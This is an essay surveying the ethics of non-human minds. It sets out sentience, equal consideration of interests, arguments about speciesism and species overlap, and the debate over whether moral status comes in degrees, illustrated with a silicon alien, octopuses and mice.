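# Whether Minds Wholly Unlike Ours Deserve Equal Moral Consideration

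## Moral patients, interests and the four questions about an unfamiliar mind

The ethics of non-human minds is the part of moral philosophy that deals with non-human beings that have, or may have, minds. Philosophers in this field ask which of these beings matter morally for their own sake, why they matter, and how much weight their good should carry compared with the good of humans. Much of the literature concerns familiar animals such as dogs, pigs and apes. The same questions are harder to answer for minds very unlike human ones: octopuses and insects, possible extraterrestrials, groups that might think as one, and artificial systems.

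Consider an alien whose body chemistry is based on silicon rather than carbon. It shares no ancestor with life on Earth and has nothing like a limb or a face. It builds devices that draw nutrition from its surroundings, and it stores what they collect. It avoids hazards well in advance and by narrow margins. It cooperates with others of its kind at a distance, using signals that have a grammar. Nothing it does looks like fear, affection or grief. Human explorers want to drill where it lives. What, if anything, do they owe it?

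The alien's behaviour fits what Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, call behavioural sophistication, the capacity for complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation. They define it only by patterns of behaviour, which leaves open whether the creature experiences anything. The alien's chemistry is invented for the sake of argument. Pober and Schwitzgebel report a finding by Petkowski and colleagues that life with silicon as the scaffold of its long molecules is "almost certainly impossible", though silicon might play a lesser part in carbon-chain life that uses sulfuric acid in place of water. The case is still useful as a thought experiment because it removes kinship, resemblance and shared emotion but keeps the intelligence.

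### Counting for one's own sake

What the explorers owe the alien depends first on whether it is a moral patient, a being that matters morally "in its own right, for its own sake", a phrase that *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) takes from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Others can wrong such a being. A moral agent is a being that can deliberate about right and wrong and be held responsible for its actions. Jones points out in *Animal Cognition and Moral Status* that it makes no sense to blame a wolf for killing cattle, but it does not follow that people may treat the wolf however they like. Jones uses "patient" only for beings that are not agents. Under the broader definition above, an ordinary adult human is both, and the alien might be too.

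The explorers could have good reasons to leave the alien alone even if it were not a moral patient. It might be the only specimen, and biologists would want it intact. *What is sentience?* gives the example of a car. I may have a duty not to wreck your car, but although the duty concerns the car, I owe it to you. A tree that stores carbon may be protected indirectly in the same way, for the sake of everyone who needs a habitable climate. Landscapes and works of art are less clear. According to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, they arguably matter in their own right but not for their own sake, because they have no interests. The distinction matters greatly for the alien because, if it were protected only for its value to science, it would lose that protection once museums had enough specimens.

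In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan distinguishes moral standing, which is whether a being counts at all, from moral status, which is how much it counts. Standing has no degrees, as *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020) explains in discussing his book, but status can vary from one being to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* uses "moral status" for both ideas, while Jones marks much the same contrast with "considerability" and "significance". Kagan's terms are more convenient for discussing strange minds, because someone can be sure that an alien has standing and have no idea of its status.

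### From reason to suffering

Immanuel Kant, writing in the 1780s, held that only persons, not things, have moral standing. He counted all rational beings as persons, who are ends in themselves. He thought animals lack reason and are therefore things, with value only as means. He still opposed cruelty to animals, but he believed that our duties concerning them are not owed to them. In his view, a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work fails in no duty to the dog, but he damages the humanity in himself and will be harder in his dealings with people.

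The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* sets out the standard problem with limiting moral claims to rational agents. Infants and people in comas lack the rational, self-reflective capacities that Kantian personhood requires. Someone who sets a cat on fire wrongs the cat, whatever the act may also do to the culprit's character. The ability to recognise moral claims makes a being an agent, but it takes a further argument to show that only agents can have such claims.

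Jeremy Bentham, a contemporary of Kant and a founder of utilitarianism, asked whether an animal can suffer, rather than whether it can reason or talk. Many philosophers have followed him. *Artificial Persons* (2026) describes sentience as the more widely held basis for moral standing, though it argues that artificial persons need not be conscious or sentient. The alien would probably pass the test of reason at once, ahead of a human baby. But its engineering and grammar don't directly give it moral standing under Bentham's test, so the explorers have to find out whether it can suffer.

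### Feeling, welfare and interests

The word "conscious" sometimes means only awake or responsive to one's surroundings. Hardly anyone disputes that animals are conscious in these ways, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* notes. In the moral debate, consciousness means subjective experience, meaning that there is, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, something it is like to be the creature in question. Smelling coffee is a conscious experience, but making red blood cells in the bone marrow is not. Birch (2024), in *The Concept of Sentience*, admits that Nagel's phrase is hardly a definition, but he keeps it because richer definitions build in assumptions that only part of the field accepts, such as that experience involves special non-physical properties.

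Valence is the felt goodness or badness of an experience. Breathlessness has negative valence, and warmth after cold has positive valence. Birch prefers the term to the names of emotions, which he thinks miss a lot even in humans. The concept has some support from psychology. James Russell asked people to group twenty-eight emotion words by similarity, and the words fell roughly into a circle around two axes, valence (from misery to pleasure) and arousal (from sleepiness to high excitement). The axes miss many distinctions, such as the one between fear and anger, which lie close together on both, but they may apply to creatures for whom "fear" and "anger" are the wrong words. The scant evidence on sharks suggests that they have damage receptors only in the head region. Birch speculates that a bodily wound might feel to a shark like the sense of impending doom that some people report during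 sepsis, which is very bad and very urgent but not located anywhere in the body. So if the explorers find nothing like grief in the alien, they have still learned little about whether its states feel good or bad to it.

Sentience is the capacity for experiences with valence, meaning experiences that feel pleasant or unpleasant. A dog that can feel pain is sentient. Some authors, including Lee (2022) in *Speciesism and Sentientism*, use the word for consciousness in general, which could include creatures that the narrower definition excludes. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have speculated that the earliest nerve nets produced a contentless feeling, like static on a television screen. A creature with only that feeling would be conscious, but it would be sentient in the narrower sense only if the feeling were pleasant or unpleasant.

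A welfare subject is a being, such as a person but not a rock, whose life can go better or worse for it. A being has an interest in whatever raises its welfare or keeps it from falling, as you have an interest in not being burned. Lee calls two interests equal when they make the same difference to the welfare of the beings who have them. He gives the example of a human and an octopus in equal pain. Their wounds may be nothing alike, but the pain lowers each one's welfare by the same amount. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can make this comparison. Lee replies that even someone who favours humans over octopuses needs the idea of equal interests, because without it they couldn't say what favouring humans means.

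People also say that oil is good for an engine and water is good for a fern. *What is sentience?* accepts this and grants machines "functional" interests and plants "biotic" ones, but denies that either kind gives moral standing, because there is no subject to care what happens. Lee thinks that no non-conscious thing clearly has interests. Both positions deny the fern moral standing, but for different reasons.

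None of these definitions mentions intelligence. Birch separates sentience from sapience, his word for human-level intelligence, and from having a unified self that persists over time. He argues that a creature could conceivably feel without having any thoughts, though he allows that in reality feeling may always come with at least a little thought. Something may also behave in complex ways without feeling. Plants respond to damage and grow towards water without, as far as anyone knows, feeling anything, and Pober and Schwitzgebel see no good evidence that existing AI systems are conscious, despite what those systems can do. Intelligence may still matter as evidence of sentience. Birch told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that intelligent animals such as octopuses have more ways to demonstrate their sentience. By the same reasoning, a less intelligent animal could suffer and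 have few ways of showing it.

Schwitzgebel and Pober's *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* argues that we should assume by default that behaviourally sophisticated aliens are conscious, since humans would otherwise be inexplicably lucky to be so. It withdraws this assumption for things designed to mimic the outward signs of consciousness. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only the conclusion that the alien is conscious. It doesn't establish that the alien's experiences have valence, which on the more widely held view is what gives the alien grounds for complaint.

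### The four questions

Suppose, though, that the explorers satisfy themselves that the alien is sentient. Then the drill collapses and injures both the alien and a member of the crew. The medic has time to treat one of them, and she treats the human. She might defend her choice by saying that the alien does not count, or that it counts for less, or that it had less to lose, or that humans may look after humans first. These defences answer four different questions:

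- Does the being count at all?
- Do its interests count as much as the equal interests of a human?
- How much welfare does it have at stake?
- May humans favour their own kind anyway?

If sentience is enough for standing, the medic can no longer claim that the alien does not count, but her other defences remain. Suppose each patient will lose 10 units of welfare if she leaves it untreated. Unitarians, in Kagan's terminology, give everyone with standing the same status, so they would say that the two losses matter equally, as Peter Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests also requires. A defender of the hierarchical view, on which status comes in degrees, might count the alien's 10 units as 5. Both sides agree that the alien has standing. A hierarchical view could even favour the alien, since Kagan accepts that some beings might have a higher status than ours.

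Now suppose the two have the same status, but the injury would harm the alien by 5 units and the human by 10. The medic should treat the human, and that choice doesn't imply that the alien has lower status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that if a rabbit loses far less by dying than an adult human does, there is much stronger reason to save the human, even if the two have the same moral status. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, warns in *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* that many conversations supposedly about status are really about capacity for welfare, the distance between the best and the worst that a creature's life can be. Capacity also differs from what is at stake on a given day, since an alien with enormous highs and lows may lose very little from a cracked shell.

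Finally, the two patients may have equal status and equal losses at stake. The medic may still claim that she is entitled to give the injured man's 10 units double weight because he is human or because he is her crewmate. A parent similarly has a special reason to protect her own child, but this does not show that her child has a higher moral status than the child next door. Reasons that come from status hold for every moral agent, including, in the encyclopedia's example, an intelligent Martian. We can therefore test the medic's reason by imagining a Martian in her place who has no tie to either patient. The Martian should also treat the human if he has higher status or more to lose, but has no reason to prefer him if the medic's only ground was fellowship.

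In each version the human's claim comes out twice as strong as the alien's, for three unrelated reasons. Rethink Priorities multiplies welfare by status to get what it calls status-adjusted welfare. Adding a factor for relationship gives a rough formula:

strength of the reason to help = welfare at stake × weight of status × weight of relationship

The formula suits people who think morality is largely about adding up welfare. Many philosophers disagree and think moral status consists mainly of protections, such as a strong presumption against killing one being to save several others. They would ask whether the alien has the same protections as a human, which a weight such as 0.5 or 1 can't express. The four questions also remain separate on this view, because an alien with every protection a human has might still have less to lose from a particular injury.

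### The cases that recur

The octopus is the usual example of an intelligent animal built very differently from a human. *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026) found that wherever a group of its relatives did not satisfy a criterion for sentience, the reason was insufficient evidence, not evidence against it. The bee is an example of an animal with a very small brain. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness of April 2024 names insects alongside cephalopods and, according to Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024), suggests that researchers may have overestimated how complex a nervous system must be for consciousness. The silicon alien is intelligent but unrelated to us. The being without feelings is conscious but finds nothing pleasant or unpleasant, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) allows that such a being might not be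 a moral patient. A group mind is a single mind made up of many individuals, each of whom may also have a mind, so even the number of moral patients is uncertain. A digital mind would run on a computer, and *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) considers two ways it might count morally, by being conscious or by setting and pursuing its own goals.

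## Equal consideration of interests

In 1789, Jeremy Bentham compared the treatment of animals with that of slaves, then asked whether animals can suffer. In the passage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes at length, he wrote that the French had already discovered that black skin is no reason to abandon a human being to a tormentor. He thought people might one day recognise that the number of a creature's legs, the hairiness of its skin and the way its spine ends are equally poor reasons.

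In the 1970s Peter Singer made this thought into a principle: we ought to "give equal consideration to like interests". A great deal depends on the word "like", and Lee states the principle more exactly. For any two welfare subjects, the interests of one matter as much as the equal interests of the other, where interests are equal if they change welfare by the same amount. Let w(x) be the difference that x makes to someone's welfare, and m(x) how much x matters morally. Then, whoever has the interests x and y:

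if w(x) = w(y), then m(x) = m(y)

The principle that equal interests matter equally is not a tautology, because how much difference something makes to a being's own life (w) is distinct from how strong a reason it gives everyone else (m). A nobleman could reject the principle without contradicting himself. He could admit that toothache ruins his servant's week exactly as it would ruin his own, and still think that the servant's toothache matters less.

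Shelly Kagan noticed that "like interests" can also mean interests that are alike in every morally relevant way. On that reading, the nobleman could accept the principle and claim that noble birth is morally relevant. Jaquet calls this reading purely formal in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, a response to Kagan's paper of the same title. It rules nothing out until someone says which differences are relevant. Singer has replied to Kagan that he means interests that are equal in terms of welfare, which is also Lee's reading.

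Strictly, the formula covers only equal interests. To choose between unequal ones, we must also assume, as Singer does, that a greater interest matters more than a smaller one.

### What the principle leaves unequal

As Singer points out in *All Animals Are Equal*, equal consideration does not require equal treatment. Jaquet imagines that Hugh, a human, benefits as much from listening to Chopin as Pete, a pig, does from wallowing in mud. We then have as much reason to give Pete mud as to give Hugh music, and no reason to play Chopin to Pete. Similarly, the fact that children can't vote does not mean that their interests matter less. They have a weaker interest in voting, or perhaps their voting would endanger other people's interests.

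The principle does not give anyone rights either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it a mistake to call Singer's position an animal rights position, as people often do. A utilitarian gives equal interests equal weight and then judges a practice by whether it satisfies more interests than it frustrates. That can justify harming an animal, and in principle a human. Suppose someone kidnaps a healthy man and painlessly kills him so that his organs can save four others. Utilitarians can object that the practice would spread fear, but the encyclopedia notes that this does not explain what is directly wrong with killing him. Tom Regan's theory of animal rights explains it by going beyond equal consideration and holding that violating a right is wrong even when circumstances are dire enough to justify the violation.

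The principle also does not imply that all lives have equal value. Suppose a diver and an octopus are caught in the same rockfall. Each is in pain that will reduce its welfare by 10 units unless someone treats it, and there is only one dose of painkiller. If a rescuer considers only these two interests, the principle gives no reason to prefer the diver, and the rescuer could choose at random.

"Equal pains" has to mean pains that do equal damage to welfare, which may not be pains that feel equally intense. McMahan points out in *Suffering and Moral Status* that suffering distracts a person and can stop him from doing nearly everything else that makes his life good. If the diver and the octopus feel pain of the same intensity but the diver also loses a day of work he loves, his interest in the painkiller is greater, and he has the stronger claim to it even if being human carries no special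 weight.

Now suppose both will die painlessly without an antidote, and there is only enough for one. The diver would otherwise live another 40 years at 10 units of welfare a year, for a total of 400 units. The octopus would live one more year, also at 10 units. The diver has forty times as much to lose, so the rescuer should save him even if she gives every unit the same weight.

McMahan's view in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death* (2015) would widen the gap. He thinks the badness of death depends on both how much good life a being loses and how strongly memory, desires and plans connect it to its future. In his view, most animals live largely in the present. If we multiply the diver's loss by 0.9 for strength of connection and the octopus's by 0.2, the losses become 360 and 2. These figures are invented, and octopuses may not have such weak ties to their future.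 But if they do, the octopus's interest in avoiding 10 units of pain now is much stronger than its interest in staying alive.

McMahan admits that his account has an awkward consequence. It can imply that we should save an animal for the sake of a few pleasant days, even if it will then live five neutral years and suffer intensely for several weeks before it dies, because the account steeply discounts suffering that is far off. Elizabeth Harman raises a similar objection with a horse called Tommy, who can have surgery and suffer moderately now, or go untreated and suffer horribly in five years. McMahan replies that Tommy should have the surgery, because he will exist either way and so his strong future interest in avoiding the agony also counts. This reply doesn't work for the first animal, which won't have any later interests if it dies now. People who find the discount implausible can drop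 it, since the diver still has far more life ahead of him.

But the principle does not always favour the human. McMahan suspects most people think it is worse to kill a person without her consent than to kill a cow, even if the cow has ten contented years left and the person has only one week, which would be less contented. Yet the cow has the stronger interest in living. Anyone who thinks killing the person is worse must either find some further harm in it or give up equal consideration in cases of killing, as defenders of a hierarchy of moral status do.

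### The argument against speciesism

Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in the 1970s while campaigning in Oxford, and he meant it as an accusation. Horta still defines it as a form of discrimination. Lee uses the word only to describe the view that human interests matter more than the equal interests of other species, which leaves open whether the view is wrong. His version of Singer's argument that it is wrong has two premises:

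1. Equal interests matter equally.
2. If speciesism is true, the interests of humans matter more than the equal interests of non-humans.
3. Therefore, speciesism is false.

The argument assumes that some non-humans have interests, which is hardly controversial. Lee found only one contemporary philosopher, R. G. Frey, who had argued that humans alone are welfare subjects, and Frey seems to have abandoned the view later. The second premise follows from the definition of speciesism, so a speciesist has to reject the first. People who say they care about something that merely tends to accompany being human, such as the potential for sophisticated thought, also reject the first premise if they give extra weight to the equal interests of beings with that potential.

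Singer compares speciesism to racism and sexism. Racists give greater weight to the interests of their own race, sexists to those of their own sex and speciesists to those of their own species. "The pattern is the same in each case", he writes. If we replace "humans" in the second premise with "white people", the argument refutes racism. Someone who rejects racism because it violates the first premise must also apply that premise to octopuses.

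But a critic might reject racism for another reason, that race does not correspond to any difference that could matter morally, whereas species often does. *Some Animals Are More Equal than Others*, a reply to Singer, rejects the comparison with women's liberation and racial equality outright. Kagan denies that speciesism has to be a mere prejudice, and Samuel Director, in *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement*, agrees but thinks the conclusion needs a better argument. According to Jaquet, Singer replies that Kagan has attacked a straw man. Singer's objection is that speciesists violate the principle of equal consideration, however carefully they may have reasoned.

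This answer depends entirely on the first premise, and Jaquet objects that the premise begs the question. A speciesist by definition denies that equal interests always matter equally, so Singer can't assume that they do in an argument against speciesism. That conflict alone doesn't show that the premise begs the question, because the premises of any valid argument rule out the denial of its conclusion. Singer still needs a reason for the first premise that a speciesist could accept.

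Singer offers human equality as the reason. Humans differ in intelligence, strength and every other capacity, so "all humans are equal" can't be a statement of fact. Singer takes it to be the moral claim that equal interests deserve equal consideration, and *Equality for Animals?* argues that a principle with this basis can't be limited to our species. Jaquet objects that a narrower principle, that the equal interests of all *humans* deserve equal consideration, explains human equality just as well. To get from the narrower principle to the broader one, Singer would have to assume that species makes no moral difference, which is what he set out to show.

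### Species overlap

Defenders of animals can reply by asking what the narrower principle rests on. If all humans deserve equal consideration and no animal does, something about humans should explain it. The argument from species overlap, once known as the argument from marginal cases, is that no capacity can:

1. If a capacity explains why all humans and no animals deserve equal consideration, then all humans have it and no animal does.
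2. Any capacity that all humans have, some animals have too.
3. Therefore, no capacity explains it.

The candidate traits illustrate the second premise. *Arguments Against Speciesism*, a forum post, lists several, including moral reasoning, the ability to reciprocate, human-like intelligence, self-awareness and plans for the future. Newborn babies can't do most of these things, and some humans with severe cognitive impairments never will. A *Study Guide* to Singer's *Animal Liberation* quotes Bentham's view that a grown horse or dog is far more rational than a month-old infant. If we require only sentience, every human who can feel pleasure or pain qualifies, but so do dogs and quite possibly octopuses. Social behaviour isn't unique to humans either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, meerkats in the Kalahari risk their own safety to stay with sick or injured relatives.

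The argument implies that we must either extend equal consideration to some animals or withdraw it from some humans, but it doesn't establish which. Most people find the second option appalling, and this is much of why the argument is persuasive. Those who want to avoid both options usually look for a basis for equal consideration other than the capacities an individual has now.

Allen Wood's proposal covers beings that potentially have a rational nature, once had one, or have part of one, which includes infants and people in comas. But many animals probably have part of a rational nature too, so the proposal doesn't restore a boundary between humans and all other animals.

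Kagan suggests that what matters is being a modal person, someone who either is or could have been rational and self-conscious. A man whose brain was damaged at birth could have been a person, unlike a mouse. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, Kagan says he is not confident that anyone can defend this view adequately, though he thinks it deserves further thought. McMahan argues in *On 'Modal Personism'* (2015) that the view fails to protect some of the humans it should. It is doubtful that someone conceived without the genes needed for a brain that can support a person's mental life could have been a person, because different genes might have produced somebody else.

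Kagan also considers the view that your interests count more if the typical adults of your species are persons. Singer replies in *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016) that this is not a form of speciesism and that natural law ethicists have commonly held it. He is right that it is not speciesism, because it can favor the silicon alien too. If the typical adults of the alien's species are rational and self-conscious, the view gives extra weight to the interests of every member of that species, including its infants. It gives no extra weight to the interests of the octopus.

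Finally, one can hold that being human matters in itself, as Setiya does in *Humanism* (2019). The overlap argument doesn't refute this view, because being human is not a capacity.

The overlap argument has another limit, which matters more for strange minds than for pigs or apes. It starts with something humans share and then finds it in animals. It can therefore support the claims of a being that feels pain as an infant does, but not those of a mind whose welfare depends on something no human has. The principle of equal consideration would still apply to such a mind if its welfare could be compared with ours.

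### Deserved suffering and the worse off

Some people who are not speciesists also deny that equal interests always matter equally. Kagan imagines two prisoners who are equally miserable for the same length of time, one innocent and the other justly imprisoned for a horrible crime. Many people think the innocent prisoner's misery matters more. If they are right, w can be the same for both while m differs, and the principle is false as it stands.

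Singer replies that equal consideration can justify punishing the guilty, because punishment deters crime and so protects future victims. Jaquet seems right that this misses the point. Kagan's intuition is about how much the guilty man's suffering matters, and someone could have it even if the punishment deterred nobody.

Jaquet's other exception concerns people who are badly off. Suppose one person has a welfare of 10 and another has 90, and we can raise either person's welfare by 5. Prioritarians think it matters more to help the first, because in their view a benefit's moral weight depends on both its size and how well off the recipient already is.

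As a utilitarian, Jaquet suspects that both intuitions are unreliable. We may have evolved to want retribution whether or not it is right. And people who favour the worse off may be treating welfare as if it were money. A hundred pounds usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, but a unit of welfare is by definition the same benefit to anyone. These explanations are speculative, and a prioritarian can accept that definition and still think a unit of welfare matters more when it goes to someone miserable.

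Neither exception directly supports favouring humans over octopuses. An octopus can't commit a crime, so if desert matters, its pain always counts in full, while a guilty human's may not. And if the octopus is worse off on a common scale of welfare, priority for the worse off favours the octopus. The exceptions help the speciesist only indirectly, by suggesting that some facts besides welfare can affect how much an interest matters. He can then propose species as another such fact.

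Jaquet tries to block that move by replacing the first premise of Singer's argument with a weaker one, that the equal interests of beings that differ only in merely biological properties deserve equal consideration. A merely biological property is a feature of the body that implies nothing about the mind, such as eye colour or foot size. Guilt and misery are not merely biological, so the weaker premise allows both exceptions. Jaquet argues that being a member of *Homo sapiens* is merely biological, because humans with severe cognitive impairments are members too.

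Most people think that parents should favour their own children, but the biological tie does not seem to be the reason. Parenthood looks like a counterexample only if that tie matters, since biological parenthood is a relation between bodies. Jaquet imagines a couple, Jim and Pam. Jim is infertile, so he steals sperm from Sam, and Pam has a daughter. Jim, not Sam, has a father's duties to the girl. It would also be wrong for a parent to favour a biological child over an adopted one on that ground alone.

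I find the weaker premise more secure than Singer's, but it gives less support for equal consideration of unfamiliar minds. A diver and an octopus differ in their minds as well as their bodies. If Jaquet's argument works, the rescuer can't justify favoring the diver because he is human, but she can still appeal to his ability to reason, which is a psychological property. Excluding that appeal would require Singer's full principle, or some other argument that differences in intelligence do not change how much a given loss matters.

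### Minds unlike ours

Philosophers who reject speciesism often use characters from science fiction. According to *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, Kagan remarked in a lecture that nobody thinks Superman matters less because he belongs to another species. James Rachels used a story by Eando Binder about a teacher from Mars whose pupils on Earth torment him. The teacher is as intelligent and sensitive as any human and has the same cares, and only his body is different.

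These are easy cases, because each character has what amounts to a human mind in an alien body. We can learn little from our sympathy with Superman about how to treat a mind that has no human cares at all. But Lee's formula covers any two welfare subjects whose interests can be compared, and it doesn't mention reason, emotion or any likeness to us. If the silicon alien loses as much from the drill as a crew member would from a broken leg, the two losses matter equally, even if no human could imagine what the alien's loss is like.

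A human and a dog easily meet both conditions. It is unclear whether the alien has interests at all. Lee favours the view that consciousness is what makes something a welfare subject, though he does not claim to have proved it. If that view is true and the alien experiences nothing, the drill may damage the alien but cannot harm it, and there is no interest to consider. But if having goals is enough to make something a welfare subject, the alien may have a lot at stake even if it feels nothing.

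The other difficulty is comparing interests across species. Lee notes that Setiya argues against comparing welfare in this way on the ground that different things are good for different subjects, though Lee finds Eden Lin's arguments against that claim compelling. If there were no fact about whether the alien's loss is greater than, smaller than or equal to the crew member's, the explorers could not use the principle to decide whom to help. Speciesists would have the same problem, since they also need the idea of equal interests.

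If there were instead a fact that the explorers could not discover, the principle would be true of the alien, but they would need an estimate to apply it. A rough estimate might be enough, since a medic who knows that one injury is far worse than another doesn't need to know by how much.

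## Degrees of moral status

If an octopus and a diver each stand to lose 10 units of welfare, the principle of equal consideration gives their losses the same weight. Kagan thinks the diver's loss matters more because the diver has greater psychological capacities. On his hierarchical view, a being's moral status rises with these capacities, and species is only a rough guide to them. He imagines a golden retriever that takes a miraculous vitamin and begins to write poetry and discuss its plans for next summer. It is still a dog, but Kagan would give it the same status as a human person.

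Unitarians, who reject such differences in status, disagree about what the single status involves. Utilitarians take it to mean equal consideration of interests, while unitarians who believe in rights give animals the same basic rights as people. Kagan grants that unitarianism is easy to apply, because anyone who knows how people should treat one another needs no further theory for animals. Those who believe in a hierarchy have to explain what it means for an animal to count for less. It may mean that the animal's interests carry less weight, or that its rights are easier to override. For example, if killing an innocent person were justified only when it saved a thousand lives, killing an octopus might be justified to save just one.

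### Why status might come in degrees

Kagan has a simple general argument for hierarchy:

1. The features that give a being moral standing come in degrees.
2. Unless something prevents it, a being with more of those features counts for more.
3. Therefore, unless something prevents it, some beings with standing count for more than others.

In *Problems with Sentientist Politics*, Valadez uses research on animal minds to argue against Alasdair Cochrane's view that all sentient animals have equal worth. In one experiment, a dolphin called Natua earned food by telling high-pitched sounds from low ones. He began to hesitate as the sounds became more alike, and when the experimenters gave him a button for skipping a trial, he used it on the hard ones. Valadez takes this to show that Natua was aware of his own uncertainty, an ability that many sentient animals probably lack. Cochrane refuses to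 base worth on moral agency because people have it to different degrees. Valadez replies that sentience also varies, so it should be just as unsuitable a basis for equality.

A unitarian can accept all of this evidence. Valadez notes that chimpanzees can suffer lasting psychological trauma, which frogs probably cannot. Equal consideration already gives the chimpanzee's trauma more weight than a frog's brief discomfort, because the trauma reduces welfare more. Valadez ties his levels of status to vulnerability and need, not to greater worth. To defend the second premise, Kagan has to show that unitarians reach the wrong conclusion even when the amounts of welfare are equal.

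### The distributive argument

Unitarians would save a drowning person before a drowning mouse, and a diver before an octopus, because a person usually has more to lose by dying, such as deeper relationships and more valuable knowledge. This reasoning implies that people are normally much better off than mice. Kagan argues that unitarians must then treat mice as a huge, neglected group that is badly off.

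The argument needs a principle about how welfare should be distributed. Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, sets out the four that Kagan considers. Prioritarians prefer to help the worse off, egalitarians object to large gaps between people, sufficientarians want to bring everyone up to an adequate level, and others want welfare to match desert. Kagan thinks the argument works with any of the four.

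On the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Suppose, for illustration, that a contented mouse has a welfare of 1, a badly off person has a welfare of 20, and the moral value of a small benefit is its size divided by the recipient's current welfare. Giving one unit to the person is then worth 1/20, while giving it to the mouse is worth 1. The mouse's claim is twenty times as strong, even though its life is going well for a mouse and the person is struggling. Kagan thinks unitarians would have to redirect public resources from people to mice, snakes and frogs, for instance by "leaving expensive cheeses around for the mice to eat". He finds this absurd and, because he is confident that distribution matters, concludes that unitarianism is false.

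His remedy is to make distributive claims depend on status. If a person has a status of 1 and a mouse 0.01, multiplying each benefit's value by the recipient's status makes the mouse's unit worth 0.01. The person's is still worth 0.05, so the person has the stronger claim. A mild hierarchy would not be enough, because a mouse with a status of 0.5 would still have a claim ten times as strong as the person's.

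Sufficientarians can adjust the baseline instead. If an adequate life is 50 for a person and 0.5 for a mouse, the person is 30 units short and the mouse has no shortfall. Kagan leaves the details open, and in *Hierarchy and the Value of Outcomes*, a chapter of his 2019 book *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, he points out problems for his own modified version of the priority view.

Anyone who thinks only total welfare matters can ignore the argument, since it depends on a distributive principle. Kagan asks them more directly whether we should help a person or an animal when each has the same amount of welfare at stake. He is inclined to help the person.

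### Nets, elves and sharks

In *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?*, Brouwer and van der Deijl deny that unitarians must spend their money on mice. Suppose $10 will buy either a malaria net that raises a person's welfare by 5 units, from 20 to 25, or a fine cheese that raises a mouse's by 0.1. Under the rule above, the net is worth roughly 5/20, or 0.25, and the cheese roughly 0.1. The net is the better purchase because the person gains fifty times as much, which outweighs the mouse's priority. This reply depends on the numbers, and Brouwer and van der Deijl suspect that it fails for sufficientarians.

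Brouwer and van der Deijl add that people may be able to be worse off than mice as well as better off, since people remember past suffering and dread what is coming. If so, the worst-off humans have the first claim to help even on the priority view. And there may be little we can do for mice. We can't lengthen their lives much, giving them cheese might disturb their habitat, and making them safer may harm other animals. They also find it odd that Kagan complains of excessive demands, since he is known for arguing that morality demands far more than people like to admit.

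These points answer a complaint about what unitarians would have to do. Crummett finds a different complaint in some of Kagan's remarks, that it is absurd to regard the gap between people and mice as objectionable at all, whether or not anyone can close it. This complaint applies directly to the choice between giving one unit of benefit to the mouse and giving one unit to the person. The benefits are equal by stipulation, so unitarians cannot appeal to the net's greater effect.

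Crummett's own objection is that Kagan's reasoning would also count against Kagan's own view. Elves in fantasy stories have roughly the same psychological capacities as humans but live many times longer. On Kagan's view, elves and humans therefore have about the same status. Humans are much worse off, so an egalitarian or a prioritarian should strongly favour human interests over elvish ones. Yet readers don't think this, and when a story shows a society discriminating against elves, they usually react as they would to racism. An elvish philosopher could use Kagan's argument to conclude that humans must have a lower status than elves, which seems just as wrong.

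Crummett thinks we react this way because we care less about inequalities that arise naturally. The gap in life expectancy between Black and white Americans is objectionable because racism causes it. A gap between people with good genes and people with bad ones bothers us much less. If elves lived longer only because society kept humans from getting the resources they needed to live as long, the story would seem unjust after all.

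Kagan then faces a dilemma. If we are right to care less about natural inequalities, unitarians can say this is why the inequality between people and mice doesn't trouble us, since nobody made mice short-lived and simple. If we are wrong to care less, we should also doubt our lack of concern about mice, which the distributive argument relies on.

Readers who distrust the elf example can consider sharks instead. Greenland sharks live for an estimated three to five hundred years, and mice for a year or two. Crummett doesn't know what a Greenland shark's mind is like, but he supposes for the sake of argument that it is about equal to a mouse's. The two animals would then have the same moral status, so hierarchy can't explain why we feel no duty to compensate the mice for their shorter lives.

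Kagan could answer that both species, like elves and humans, already live long enough to live well. But Crummett argues that our sense of a decent lifespan follows what is normal for the species. We would think a shark had been cheated if it died at two, and elves would think the same of an elf who died at eighty. Kagan's baselines are supposed to depend on psychological capacities, which are the same within each pair. It would be a strange coincidence if the normal human lifespan were just long enough for beings with our minds.

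Crummett's dilemma badly weakens the distributive argument, though it doesn't show that unitarianism is true. Kagan can still appeal to his inclination to help the person when equal welfare is at stake. That inclination may be hard to trust, because he also thinks almost everyone underestimates what animals can think and feel. Someone who tries to imagine a mouse with as much at stake as a person may be imagining one with less at stake.

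### Counting the same capacity twice

Critics of hierarchy also object that it counts the same capacities twice. In the earlier antidote example, the diver stood to lose 400 units of welfare and the octopus 10, partly because the diver's mind allows him a richer life. If status also rises with the same mental capacities, and the octopus has a status of 0.1, its claim falls from 10 to 1. The diver's claim is then 400 times as strong as the octopus's instead of 40, although we have learned nothing new about either.

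In other cases the capacities seem irrelevant. Brouwer and van der Deijl imagine a villain who forces us to divide a fixed amount of pain between a human and an animal, both of whom will forget it immediately. The human's ability to appreciate fine art would normally give her more to lose, but here it makes no difference to what she suffers, so it is hard to see why it should make her pain matter more.

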